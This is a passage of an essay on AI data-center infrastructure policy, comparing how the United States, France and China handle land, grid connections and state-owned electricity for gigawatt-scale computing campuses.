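Control of power in the United States is divided among jurisdictions, and companies use that to their advantage. For example, xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Local opposition can still threaten a project. In October 2026 the Memphis city council voted 7–5 to postpone a decision on a 12-month freeze on new data centers, according to Baxtel's *xAI*.

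The US federal government can offer its own land, much as Chinese cities do. In 2025 the Department of Energy picked 16 federal sites for AI data centers. One of them, a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, should get more than 1.2 gigawatts of computing and up to 4.6 gigawatts of new generation and storage. The Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026) reports that construction should finish in 2031, six years after the department chose the site. Part of the site will probably open earlier. But private companies have moved faster on private land, which suggests that a lack of land was not holding them back.

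The United States has long had publicly owned power too. Memphis gets its electricity from a city utility and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, but xAI still brought its own turbines there.

### France as a test

France is the best Western test of whether public ownership is enough. The state has owned all of EDF, the main electricity producer, since 2023. EDF owns the main distribution company and just over half of RTE, which runs the high-voltage grid, and public financial institutions hold most of the rest. France also has power to spare. It exported 89 billion kWh more than it imported in 2024, according to RTE:

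89 billion kWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 10 GW.

On average, France exported enough electricity to power ten one-gigawatt data center campuses, most of it low-carbon. Unlike China, it can also buy Nvidia's best chips. If state ownership and surplus power were the deciding factors, France should be one of the leading places to build AI.

The French government has tried to use this advantage. In February 2025, EDF offered developers four of its own sites, with about 2 gigawatts of grid connections already available, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI. A 2023 law lets the government speed up planning for industrial projects of major national interest. By November 2026, however, the three largest AI data centers in Epoch AI's ranking were all American, as were the five largest under construction.

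Money explains much of this. The French pledges cover several years and depend heavily on foreign investors, while Amazon alone planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026. France has one well-known model developer, Mistral, and no cloud business close to the size of Amazon's or Alibaba's. EDF can offer a connected site, but a customer must still have $38 billion to spend on filling it.

French law also limits how far the state can favor a project. European Union rules require grid companies to treat users without discrimination, and the European Commission can block subsidies that distort competition. Residents can challenge permits in the administrative courts. Although the French government owns the power company, it would have to defend a decision to put one AI laboratory ahead of every other customer, both in public and probably before a judge.

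France's surplus also has limits. The country relies on electric heating, so exports shrink in cold weather, when a data center still needs its full supply. In 2022, repairs shut many reactors and France imported more power than it exported. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that 30 gigawatts of AI would take about half of French generating capacity. That share fits France's average output of around 61 gigawatts better than its installed capacity, which is much higher. By either measure, France could host several gigawatt-scale campuses but not an industry on the American scale.

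### Which parts Western states could copy

Building substations before customers arrive would be the easiest part of China's approach to copy, and it doesn't require state ownership. In much of the American South and West, a single regulated company, usually private, owns both the power plants and the wires. It can plan a plant and a line together, and a state regulator lets it recover the cost from customers. Wood Mackenzie's *With the US data center pipeline surging, regulated utilities are proving advantaged* finds that these companies connect large users more easily than utilities in regions where separate companies compete to generate power.

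That is close to how State Grid's subsidiaries build ahead of demand in the hubs, and it carries the same risk that other customers will have to pay for unused substations. American regulators can reduce the risk by requiring developers to pay deposits or sign long contracts, but each such condition slows the process somewhat. Chinese grid companies face less pressure from voters over electricity bills, and this may be the hardest part of the system for Western governments to copy.
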